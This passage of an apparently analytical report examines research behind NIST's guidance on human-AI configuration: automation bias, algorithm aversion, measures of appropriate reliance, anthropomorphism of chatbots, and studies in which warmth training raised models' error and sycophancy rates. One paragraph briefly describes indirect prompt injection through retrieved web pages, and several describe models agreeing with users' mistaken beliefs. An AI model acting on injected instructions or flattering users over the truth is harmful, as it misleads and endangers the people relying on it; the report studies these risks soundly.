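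Shaw and Nave cite this study as evidence that repeated deference to AI can erode doctors' skills. That is plausible, and a six-point drop would matter to patients. But the study was observational, so the drop could also reflect changes in the patients, the doctors' workload or the choice of which examinations to do without AI. The study also recorded only what doctors found and didn't measure how much they had deferred to the system. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to months with or without AI, then tested all of them unaided, would give a clearer answer.

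Students who rely on AI may not learn the skill in the first place. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained from them. The effect varied with age and supervision. The paper's explanation is that generative AI can take over the reasoning, which calculators and spreadsheets left to the student. The results are consistent with this explanation, but time spent and knowledge retained do not show what students were thinking as they worked.

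How people use the system probably matters a good deal. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that generative AI can support students' critical thinking when they use it reflectively and with guidance, but that unstructured use tends to weaken their critical thinking. The review also cites research in which people who monitored and restricted their own use showed stronger critical thinking, though this may be partly because stronger thinkers are more inclined to restrict their use.

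### Approving what an assistant does

An AI assistant that acts through a user's accounts may ask for permission before it sends an email, deletes a file or buys something. A user who approves a harmful action without reading the request makes an error of commission. She can also make an error of omission, for example if the assistant shares a private document during a task she approved, without having mentioned this in its request.

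The experiments with chatbots are only indirect evidence on this, because participants answered questions and did not authorise actions. The pilots who shut down a working engine are a closer comparison, but they had an alarming message and little time, while an assistant's requests are mostly dull. People may pay less attention to dull requests, because reading them so rarely seems to matter.

The incentive to read each request can be weak. Suppose an assistant makes 40 requests a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and reading each takes 15 seconds. The user would spend ten minutes a day reading and find a harmful request about once every 25 days, after more than four hours of reading in total. Few people would do this to prevent a misplaced calendar entry, though many would to prevent the loss of their family photographs.

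Approval records can't show how often people read the requests. A user who approves 99% of them may be reading carefully and finding little to reject, or clicking without looking. Researchers would need to record how long people look at each request, or plant harmful requests in a safe test environment and count how many are approved.

Attackers make past experience with an AI assistant an even poorer guide to its behavior. NIST describes indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system is likely to retrieve, such as a web page. A user who has approved 1,000 harmless requests has learned something about the assistant's ordinary mistakes, but very little about what it will request after reading such a page.

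Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode a user's ability to "meaningfully control" an AI system. Permission requests are vulnerable to this. They give the user formal control over every action, but if she approves them by habit, they may mainly make her responsible for the result.

### When deference makes sense

Accepting wrong answers from AI may not always be a bias. If a system is right more often than the person using it, she will usually do better by following it, even though she will also follow some of its errors. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be optimal where the system is statistically superior.

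The experiments give this objection some support. Students with the flight aid made more errors when it failed, but on average they responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. Similarly, if the chatbot had been wrong half the time, people with access to it would have averaged about 51% on the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone.

One can estimate from the published averages how reliable each system had to be for people to benefit from it, assuming they would have behaved the same way if it had been more or less reliable.

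| Experiment | Gain when the system is right | Loss when it is wrong | Reliability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, flight simulator | 13 points | 52 points | about 80% |
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | 25 points | 14 points | about 36% |

The simulator figure is probably a little too high, because the scoring seems to have counted students without the aid as correct on every event where it would have misled them. The contrast with the puzzles is still informative. The students could read the gauges well by themselves, so the aid could improve their results only slightly but could make them much worse. The puzzles were hard for people working alone, so even a poor adviser could help.

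Doctors may sometimes defer too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned physicians to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Access to the model did not significantly improve their scores. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources. At least on these written cases, the physicians with access would probably have done better if they had followed the model more often. Models have improved a great deal since, which strengthens the case for deference on similar tasks.

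But a system can be better than a person and still be worth checking. What matters is whether the check improves the result by more than it costs. With *e* and *c* again standing for the error rate and the share of errors caught, *L* for the harm from an error and *k* for the cost of checking, a check is worthwhile when

*e* × *c* × *L* > *k*

This also supplies the comparison that NIST leaves out of section 2.7. Suppose one summary in 500 is wrong, the doctor catches 80% of the errors when she checks, and each check takes $4 worth of her time. Checking is worthwhile if an average error does more than $2,500 of harm. A wrong allergy could easily do that, while a wrong postcode almost never would, so it would be sensible for her to check allergies every time and ignore postcodes. The formula leaves out the correct entries that she might change by mistake. Including them would raise the threshold.

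Deference therefore fails when people extend it from cases where errors do little harm to cases where they do serious harm. It also fails when a system's average accuracy hides a weakness on the task at hand, as with the film that all three stronger models got wrong. A person who knows the subject may notice such a weakness, but only if she still compares the output with what she knows. Deferring may also weaken this ability over time, so a doctor who saves time this year by not examining images herself could be less able to catch the system's errors next year.

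Deferring to AI may be reasonable for one person but not for a large group. NIST warns in the Profile that when many organisations use the same model for important decisions, they become exposed to the same failures at the same time. Doctors who work independently make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch some of them. But if 100 doctors all accept the same model's answer, a mistake in it affects every patient it applies to, and a second opinion from another of those doctors won't help.

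A doctor who signs every summary without reading it may also be acting sensibly, because she would rarely find an error. But an employer that counts her signature as a safeguard may buy a less accurate tool or skip its own tests.

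## When do people trust AI too little, and how is well-placed trust measured?

A doctor who rejects a correct AI summary can harm a patient, and so can one who accepts a false summary. Psychologists studied this kind of mistake long before chatbots existed. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing human forecasts with statistical formulas, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. A later analysis of 136 studies put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%, but people often preferred the human forecaster.

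### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015, first online 2014) tested one explanation in five experiments: people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing it make a mistake. NIST links to their paper, *Algorithm Aversion*, in section 2.7.

In the first experiment, 361 people played a business school admissions officer whose task was to predict how past students had performed relative to their classmates, using information such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw how they did, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own next ten forecasts or the model's, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles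 of the true result.

The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, and the participants' own $1.38. But people who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who saw both sets of forecasts, although 83% of such participants across the five experiments saw the model do better. Their confidence in the model averaged 2.63 on a five-point scale, against 3.04 for people who had seen nothing. Confidence in their own forecasts was almost the same in both groups, at 2.66 and 2.70.

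Some of this lost confidence was a reasonable correction. In another of the experiments, participants predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. People who learn this should lower their expectations of the model, and they make a mistake only if they then switch to a worse forecaster. In this task, the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model.

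*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports two further experiments. Participants did not abandon an AI forecaster when its past error was the same as the human's, but they did when its error was larger than they expected from a human. These results suggest that people compare the two forecasters fairly sensibly and tolerate imperfect AI better than earlier research indicated.

The two papers may conflict less than they seem to. In the admissions task, the model was off by about 23 percentiles on average and people by about 27, a difference that a participant could easily miss over 15 forecasts. The model's advantage was much more obvious in the airline task, and judging by the published test statistics, the aversion among people who saw both sets of forecasts was less than half as strong there. But it did not disappear, and the airline experiments also differed in other ways, such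 as being run online.

### Aversion or appreciation?

Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, contrast these results with Logg and colleagues' 2019 finding that people were more likely to take advice about forecasts and music from an algorithm than from a person. Researchers call this **algorithm appreciation**.

Experience with an algorithm probably explains part of the difference. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in its forecasts than in human ones. People may therefore often favor algorithms until they see them make mistakes.

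People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the kind of choice they are given. Dietvorst's participants in the admissions task had to hand over all ten forecasts or none, while someone who takes advice keeps the final say. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Doctors might therefore resist a hospital's AI tool less if they can edit its summaries than if the summaries go straight into the record.

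Trust also depends on whom the algorithm would replace. Participants seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger's forecasts than against their own, though the two results come from separate experiments. Jones-Jang and Park suggest that the stakes could matter too, since people may welcome an algorithm's advice about music but not want it to decide a lawsuit.

Some reasons for refusing an algorithm have little to do with its accuracy. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) includes the desire for agency and moral or emotional qualms among the causes of aversion. For example, a defendant might prefer a human judge because she wants a person to hear her, even if she believed that an algorithm would make fewer errors. NIST's phrase "unnecessarily 'averse'" would apply to her only if accuracy were all she ought to care about.

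### Do NIST's other citations support its claims?

NIST also links a paper by Jones-Jang and Park, apparently to support its sentence on automation bias. But the paper uses that term for the expectation that AI will perform consistently, and it measures how fair people think a decision was rather than whether anyone defers to a system.

In the first of its two experiments, 541 American adults read a scenario in which either a patient died after brain surgery or they themselves lost a lawsuit over stolen savings. The surgeon or jury was human in some versions and an AI robot in others. On a five-point scale, people rated the fairness of the human's decision at 2.72 and the AI's at 2.28.

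Jones-Jang and Park identify two beliefs that affected the AI's rating. People thought the AI had performed less consistently, which lowered its rating by 0.10 points, and that it had less control over the outcome, which raised its rating by 0.03. Together these beliefs account for only 0.07 of the 0.44-point gap. One possible reason for the rest is that the human surgeon was a veteran with a Harvard degree, while the robot had no stated credentials.

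In the second experiment, 599 people read scenarios that gave them either a 97% or a 50% chance of success, for example in getting a dream job. They judged AI and human decisions similarly when the chance was 50%, but judged the AI more harshly when it was 97%. Jones-Jang and Park conclude that people punish AI when it falls short of the perfection they expect. But the 97% was the applicant's chance of getting the job, not the AI's reliability. A rejection at 97% looks more like a mistake than one at 50%, so the result may show only that people forgive an apparent mistake less readily when AI makes it.

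This harshness may depend on what people are used to. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) examined it in two studies with 1,199 participants. As the title indicates, presenting an algorithm as the conventional way to make a decision can offset the bias against its errors.

NIST cites one remaining paper, *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2023), for its claim that people may "unjustifiably perceive" generative AI content to be of higher quality than content from other sources. Zhang and Gosline asked ten professional content creators from a large consulting firm to write short product advertisements and messages for public campaigns, such as one to encourage recycling. ChatGPT-4 did the same tasks. The professionals and ChatGPT-4 also each wrote texts using a draft by the other.

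About 1,200 people then rated the texts. Raters who didn't know the sources were more satisfied with the texts for which ChatGPT-4 decided the final version, and would have paid more for them. Among other raters, knowing who or what had written each text raised satisfaction with texts written by professionals alone by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and raised the price they would pay for them by roughly 20%. It made no significant difference to their opinion of texts that involved AI.

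The study therefore gives NIST's claim almost no support. Raters who preferred the AI's texts without knowing the source cannot have been deferring to a machine. The only bias the experiment detected was in favour of people, and raters still judged the AI's texts to be as good or better. To show that a preference for AI content is unjustified, researchers would need a separate measure of quality, such as whether an advertisement sold more air fryers or whether an answer was true. NIST's worry is more plausible for factual content, where good prose can hide an error, but the study tested only persuasive writing.

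### Professionals, and whether aversion is fading

NIST's claim about aversion concerns human experts, but most of Dietvorst's participants were not experts in what they were predicting. His paper cites a 1986 study in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a decision rule and performed worse as a result. It also cites research from 2013 in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person, so a doctor who trusts a tool might still avoid it to protect her reputation. Neither study involved generative AI.

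Dietvorst's results also give some support to NIST's idea that aversion comes from not knowing how AI works. Participants believed human forecasters were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that convincing people that models can learn might reduce aversion, though they did not test this.

The advertising study offers limited evidence that professionals may trust generative AI too little. When professionals could use or edit a ChatGPT-4 draft, raters who did not know the sources liked the results about as much as the professionals' unaided work, and less than the texts ChatGPT-4 had written or finalised. By that measure, the professionals would have done better to leave the drafts unedited. However, there were only ten professionals, and they may have edited out of habit more than distrust. The physicians in the trial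 by Goh and colleagues may also have used AI too little, since access to a language model barely helped them.

*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* notes that some studies of how the public responds to advice from generative AI find a preference for human output, while others find the opposite. It suggests that which they prefer depends partly on whether people are evaluating the content as bystanders.

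Aversion seems weaker with chatbots than it was with Dietvorst's model. Payment and feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants more sceptical of the chatbot, as Dietvorst would predict, but they still followed most of its wrong answers. If Tariq and colleagues are right about convention, aversion should also fade as AI becomes the usual way to do a task.

These results do not establish a decline over time. Shaw and Nave's participants could decide puzzle by puzzle whether to follow a chatbot that gave reasons for its answers, while Dietvorst's had to accept or reject a model that gave only numbers. Researchers would need to repeat the same experiment over several years to separate a change in attitudes from a change in task. Rising use would not establish a decline either, because a lawyer may consult a chatbot every day and still reject its good answers.

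### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers need to compare a person's decisions with the right answers to find out whether she trusts a system too little or too much. Asking her how much she relies on it is a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own reports of reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice.

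The simplest measure of appropriate reliance is how often a person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. But people can agree with advice without relying on it. If a doctor and an AI system both diagnose pneumonia, we can't tell from her final answer whether she relied on the system or would have reached the same diagnosis alone.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve this by asking for two answers. The person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. The researchers count only the cases in which her first answer and the advice differed and one of them was right, and they calculate two rates:

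- **Relative AI reliance** is how often she switches to the AI's answer when she was wrong and it was right. A low rate indicates under-reliance.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often she keeps her answer when she was right and the AI was wrong. A low rate indicates over-reliance.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each judge whether 100 scans show a tumour. She keeps her answer whenever the two agree.

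| Before she sees the advice | Cases | What she does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 79 |

Her relative AI reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The simpler measure would give her a higher score, because she ends up agreeing with the AI in 75 of the 80 cases where it is right, or 94%. But in 60 of those 75 cases she already had the answer.

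The doctor would have got 70 scans right alone, and the AI would have got 80. Together they get 79, so the advice helps her, but the hospital would have done slightly better by using the AI alone. If she had switched to the AI's answer whenever only the AI was right, and kept her own whenever only she was right, they would have got 90. Neither had the right answer for the remaining ten.

The pair beats the AI only if the doctor rescues more cases by holding firm than she loses by refusing to switch. Here she rescues four and loses five. With *A* for the number of cases where only the AI is right and *H* for those where only the human is right, the condition is

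*H* × relative self-reliance > *A* × (1 − relative AI reliance)

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so this doctor fails their test even though her accuracy has just risen by nine points. The test is demanding, and it makes more sense for deciding whether the hospital should keep both the doctor and the AI on the task than for judging how well she uses advice. The researchers accept that other standards, such as ethical or legal ones, may suit other tasks.

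Their experiment found a good deal of under-reliance. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple AI classifier. They switched to the classifier's answer in only 30% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. When the classifier also highlighted the words behind its answer, the rate of correct switching rose to 39%, a statistically borderline result, while the rate of correctly keeping their own answer barely changed. Participants still did not do significantly better than they would have alone. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that the classifier was right only half the time, so its advice was of little use overall.

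Two rates are useful because a change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch when they should than explanations that only listed important features. But people who saw examples were also less likely to hold firm when they should than people who saw no explanation. A single score can hide this because it can rise when people follow more advice of every kind, if most of that advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice in 38% of cases with explanations and 40% without. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

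The method requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, which may make them more reluctant to change it. In ordinary use, many people consult a chatbot before they have formed an opinion, so these experiments may overestimate how often people resist wrong advice.

Beating the AI also becomes harder as the AI improves. Suppose a new system gets 98 of the 100 scans right, and the doctor, who still gets 70 right alone, is correct on one of the two it misses. To beat its score, she must keep her own answer on that scan and switch to the AI's answer on all 29 scans where she is wrong and it is right. If she fails to switch on even one, she can at best match its score. With such a system, the hospital might do better to ask her to review only the kinds of scan on which doctors have outperformed it.

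## Why do people treat chatbots as persons, and what does that change?

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, applied a simple rule and returned part of the sentence as a question. If a user typed that she was unhappy, ELIZA might ask how long she had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it produced a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Some people confided in it anyway. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

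Researchers now call this the **ELIZA effect**. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) describe it as crediting a program with more understanding or feeling than its workings warrant. They discuss the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's argument that the impression soon disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues reply that this doesn't show the impression is correct, since a more capable system might produce a stronger ELIZA effect.

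In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University found that people apply social rules even to computers that aren't made to seem human. In one experiment, people took a lesson on a computer and then rated its teaching. They gave higher ratings when they answered on the same computer than on a different one, much as people tend to be kinder when they evaluate a teacher face to face. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports that other early studies found that people apply social stereotypes to computers and respond to a computer's personal disclosures with their own.

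Nass's participants were experienced computer users who denied that they would be polite to a machine. People can therefore treat a computer as a person in some ways, perhaps out of habit, without believing that it is one.

### Three causes

The most influential explanation comes from the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, who proposed in a 2007 paper that three things determine how much people anthropomorphize.

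The first is knowledge. People know more about being human than about anything else, so they use human minds as a model for things they don't understand. Someone with a better model, such as an engineer who knows how a chatbot produces text, should rely less on the human model.

People also want to predict and explain what happens around them, and guessing at intentions is a quick way to do it. If a chatbot gives a strange answer, a user may find it more helpful to assume it misunderstood her than to think about word probabilities.

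Finally, people want company. Those who lack it may look for it in pets, gods or machines.

All three causes apply unusually strongly to chatbots. They use language, which until recently only people could do fluently. They can answer the same question differently on different days, and they are available at any hour. But people need very little encouragement to treat things as persons. Freire and colleagues recall an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people watched a short animation of triangles and circles and described it as a story of pursuit, conflict and escape.

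Díaz and colleagues point to research suggesting that anthropomorphism is partly automatic, so digital literacy alone may not prevent it. This is a problem for NIST's account of human-AI configuration, which puts much of the blame on people's limited knowledge of AI.

### Cues in the design and beliefs in the user

Companies build **human-like cues** into chatbots, such as a name, a voice, the word "I", claims to have feelings, expressions of empathy and a memory of earlier conversations. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) uses a classification that sorts such cues by whether they make a system look, talk, act or think like a human. Anthropomorphism happens in the user's mind. Cues can encourage it, but a user may ignore them, and people also see faces in car headlights that nobody meant to look like faces.

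*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured the cues in conversation. The researchers had a language model play the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. They checked every reply for 14 human-like behaviours, mostly using other language models as judges. In one example, the simulated user asked how the chatbot dealt with uncomfortable situations. The chatbot replied that deep breaths helped, and that it would step outside for a few minutes if things became overwhelming.

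The four chatbots behaved similarly. Only using first-person pronouns and validating the user appeared in more than half of each chatbot's replies. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a tester who checked only the first reply would miss many of them. Human-like behaviour in one reply made it more likely in the next. Such behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching.

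These frequencies probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, because the opening questions invited human-like answers. One asked about the chatbot's favourite childhood activity.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the behaviours affect real people by having 1,101 participants talk to one of two versions of Gemini for 10 to 20 minutes. They instructed one version to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. Participants rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. This is good evidence that the behaviours increase anthropomorphism, but the experiment changed them all together, so it can't show which ones were responsible.

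People see chatbots as human-like even without the most obvious cues, such as a claim to be human. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in ten countries to talk to GPT-4o for about four minutes. They instructed the chatbot not to pretend to be human or attribute human characteristics to itself. Almost 68% of participants still found it somewhat or completely human-like, 78% called it empathetic, and 75% called it conscious.

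The last figure may be less dramatic than it looks. When asked to explain what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% of people mentioned consciousness. More common answers were how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how quickly it replied (23%). Some people may have ticked "conscious" to mean something like alert or responsive.

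The way a company describes a chatbot can also change what people believe about it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video believed more strongly that language models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory. The researchers got the same result with 604 people nine months later. An advertisement that calls a chatbot a friend could therefore encourage anthropomorphism even if the chatbot has no name or face.

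### Do people trust a human-like chatbot more?

A common worry is that people who see a chatbot as human-like will trust it too much and accept its mistakes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes human-like language as the most fundamental model characteristic that can contribute to over-reliance. The worry is justified only if human-likeness raises trust and trust leads people to accept wrong answers.

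*The Decision to Verify* (2026) provides good support for the claim about wrong answers. People who trusted a chatbot more were less accurate when its initial answer was wrong, but more accurate when it was right.

The evidence that human-likeness raises trust is much more mixed. In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave 2,400 people in six countries different versions of a chatbot. One change made its presentation more human-like, with a human name and emoji, an informal tone and varying response times. The other made its social behaviour more human-like, with features such as warmth, empathy and follow-up questions. Together the changes raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Separately they raised them by 0.20 and 0.18, so the two effects seem to add up.

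Trust did not rise in the same way. The researchers measured it with a survey and a game played for real money. A design that increased trust in one country could reduce it in another. Human-like design also had no significant effect on how intelligent or competent people thought the chatbot was. This is strong evidence against a universal effect, but the conversations avoided sensitive topics, so they might be poor evidence about someone who has confided in a chatbot for months.

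Human-like descriptions don't seem to raise trust much either. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional products, such as two AI tutors. One description in each pair used human-like language, such as saying that the system knows or decides things, and the other avoided it. When participants chose which product they would trust for their own use, they picked the human-like description 2,544 times (51%) and the plain one 2,441 times (49%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

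There were exceptions. People tended to prefer the human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants, and in one round of the study they preferred the plain descriptions of drones. The study made so many comparisons that some of these differences may be due to chance. Participants read about products that didn't exist, so the experiment measured what they said they would trust, not what they would do after a conversation.

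Other studies give the worry more support. Ibrahim and colleagues cite 2024 research in which human-like systems seemed more accurate to users. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,000 interactions. They found that warmth and cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels rather than sharing it) predicted both human-likeness and trust. Competence predicted trust but not human-likeness.

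Warmth may affect trust directly, which would reconcile these results. A chatbot that seems kind might then seem both more human and more trustworthy, even if seeming human doesn't itself increase trust. If so, removing a chatbot's name and face would do little to reduce misplaced trust, and people could still place too much trust in a cold but impressive system.

People's beliefs about what a system is may also affect how much they rely on it. In Chen and colleagues' follow-up, people who had watched the video presenting language models as machines were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. But the videos' effects on reliance were mixed overall, and the companion video did not make people believe whatever they read.

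All this weakens the best argument for NIST's decision to put anthropomorphism and over-reliance in one category, which was that anthropomorphism may cause over-reliance. It probably does for some people and some systems, but a company can't assume that making its chatbot seem less human will also make users check its answers.

Anthropomorphism can also be useful. Díaz and colleagues note that it can help people interact with a system in socially appropriate ways and calibrate their trust in it. For example, a voice assistant could sound hesitant when it was likely to be wrong, a familiar human signal that could prompt users to check its answer. Human-like cues can also increase emotional connection and people's intention to buy something, though increased buying mainly benefits the seller.

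Users don't always want chatbots to write like people. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Myra Cheng, Sunny Yu and Dan Jurafsky in which readers preferred less human-like text in many settings.

### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

A friendly chatbot could harm people even if they trusted it no more than any other, because training it to be friendly might also make it wrong more often. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing the facts, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. They told GPT-4o to offer reassurance, validate the user's feelings and use a style suited to a trusted friend, according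 to the instructions in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

The warm models answered questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worse combinations of model and question. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when they stated a mistaken belief, which suggests that warmth encourages sycophancy.

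In the hospital calculation, warmth training raises *e*, the system's error rate. Suppose the rate rises from 10% to 17.4% and a user catches half of the errors. Uncaught errors then rise from 5 to 8.7 per 100 answers. If the friendly tone also makes the user less careful, so that she catches only 40%, they rise to 10.4. These catch rates are invented, and the evidence on trust suggests that the effect of tone on how carefully people check would vary a good deal between users.

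Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Most of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is to blame. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One version of the data had warm replies, and another kept ChatGPT's original replies as a neutral comparison. If warmth were the main cause, training on the neutral replies should have done much less damage. The table gives the share of correct answers on three tests that both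 studies used, averaged over Shi and colleagues' three models.

| Test | Before training | After neutral training | After warm training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Neutral training harmed the models' performance about as much as warm training did. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models got worse mainly because the training conversations were unlike the test questions.

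Both studies could be right about the models they tested. The comparison with cold training covered only larger models, while all of Shi and colleagues' models had about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). The one model in both studies, a small version of Meta's Llama, was also the only one in the earlier study that lost broad knowledge after warmth training. Any further training may therefore make small models worse, while larger ones may get worse mainly from warmth training. The neutral comparison also has a weakness, because its replies came from a version of ChatGPT from 2023 or earlier, and training a newer model to imitate an older one could make it worse whatever the tone.

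Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that warmth does worsen performance. When they used training data closer to the tests, the models mostly kept their accuracy, but the warm versions' scores fell by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. For all three models, versions trained to vary their tone with the task did better. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm all the time reduced its general knowledge score from 73% to 62%, while instructing it to be warm only about emotional matters did not. The safest reading is that constant warmth is risky, and that developers can avoid much of the damage by matching the tone to the question.

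These are old or small models by the standards of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the warmth training on the newest ones. *FIGS* (2026) offers indirect evidence from eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With a basic prompt, they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in every model, but seven of the eight then failed more often to acknowledge people's feelings appropriately. Current models still show some tension between accuracy and warmth, at least when a developer tries to balance them with a simple instruction.

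Personality may matter as well as tone. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 models playing 275 characters and reports that more agreeable characters were more sycophantic.

### What NIST asks organisations to track

NIST shows some concern about human-like language in the Profile. A footnote objects to both "hallucination" and "fabrication" on these grounds, and NIST prefers "confabulation". That choice is odd, because neurologists use the word for false memories that patients sincerely report. Avoiding human terms altogether is difficult. Freire and colleagues point out that even "ChatGPT says" gives the program the role of a speaker. Judging by Inie and colleagues' results, word choice probably has little effect on trust.

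In action MS-2.5-004, NIST suggests that organisations "track and document instances of anthropomorphization" in a system's interface. Its examples are human images, mentions of human feelings, and "cyborg imagery or motifs".

Mentions of feelings are a sensible choice because they are among the behaviours that Ibrahim and colleagues counted. The images are harder to justify as a priority. Hardly any of the reasons commonly given by participants in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' study involved pictures, and the researchers used a robot emoji to make one version of their chatbot seem less human. A cyborg is part human, so the comparison is not exact, but it's far from obvious that futuristic pictures encourage people to treat a chatbot as a person.

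NIST's examples also leave out the behaviours that were most common in conversation (validation and first-person speech) and the qualities that users noticed most, such as the flow of the conversation. An employee could check a chatbot's home screen for faces and robots and find nothing, even though a customer who talks to it for an hour might feel guilty about leaving it alone over a holiday.

In NIST's defence, its list is only a set of examples, and an organisation could read "interface" broadly enough to include the chatbot's replies. NIST also wrote the action before Ibrahim and colleagues published their test. But even a complete list of cues would cover only the design, while the risk NIST defines depends on how the user responds. The chatbot that 68% of people found human-like had instructions not to claim human characteristics, so it might have passed an inspection based on NIST's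 examples. The action doesn't mention advertising either, although Chen and colleagues changed people's beliefs with a video alone.

In a more useful version, the organisation would run long conversations on the subjects its customers discuss and count the human-like behaviours in every turn. It would also ask customers what they believe about the system, for example whether it has feelings or would miss them, and test whether they notice its mistakes. The count would need some judgement, because telling a lonely user once that it loves her may matter more than a chatbot's frequent use of "I". Ibrahim and colleagues regard first-person pronouns as relatively harmless, but they link claims of inner states to over-reliance and expressions of attachment to emotional dependence.

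## Do people become emotionally dependent on chatbots, and does it harm them?

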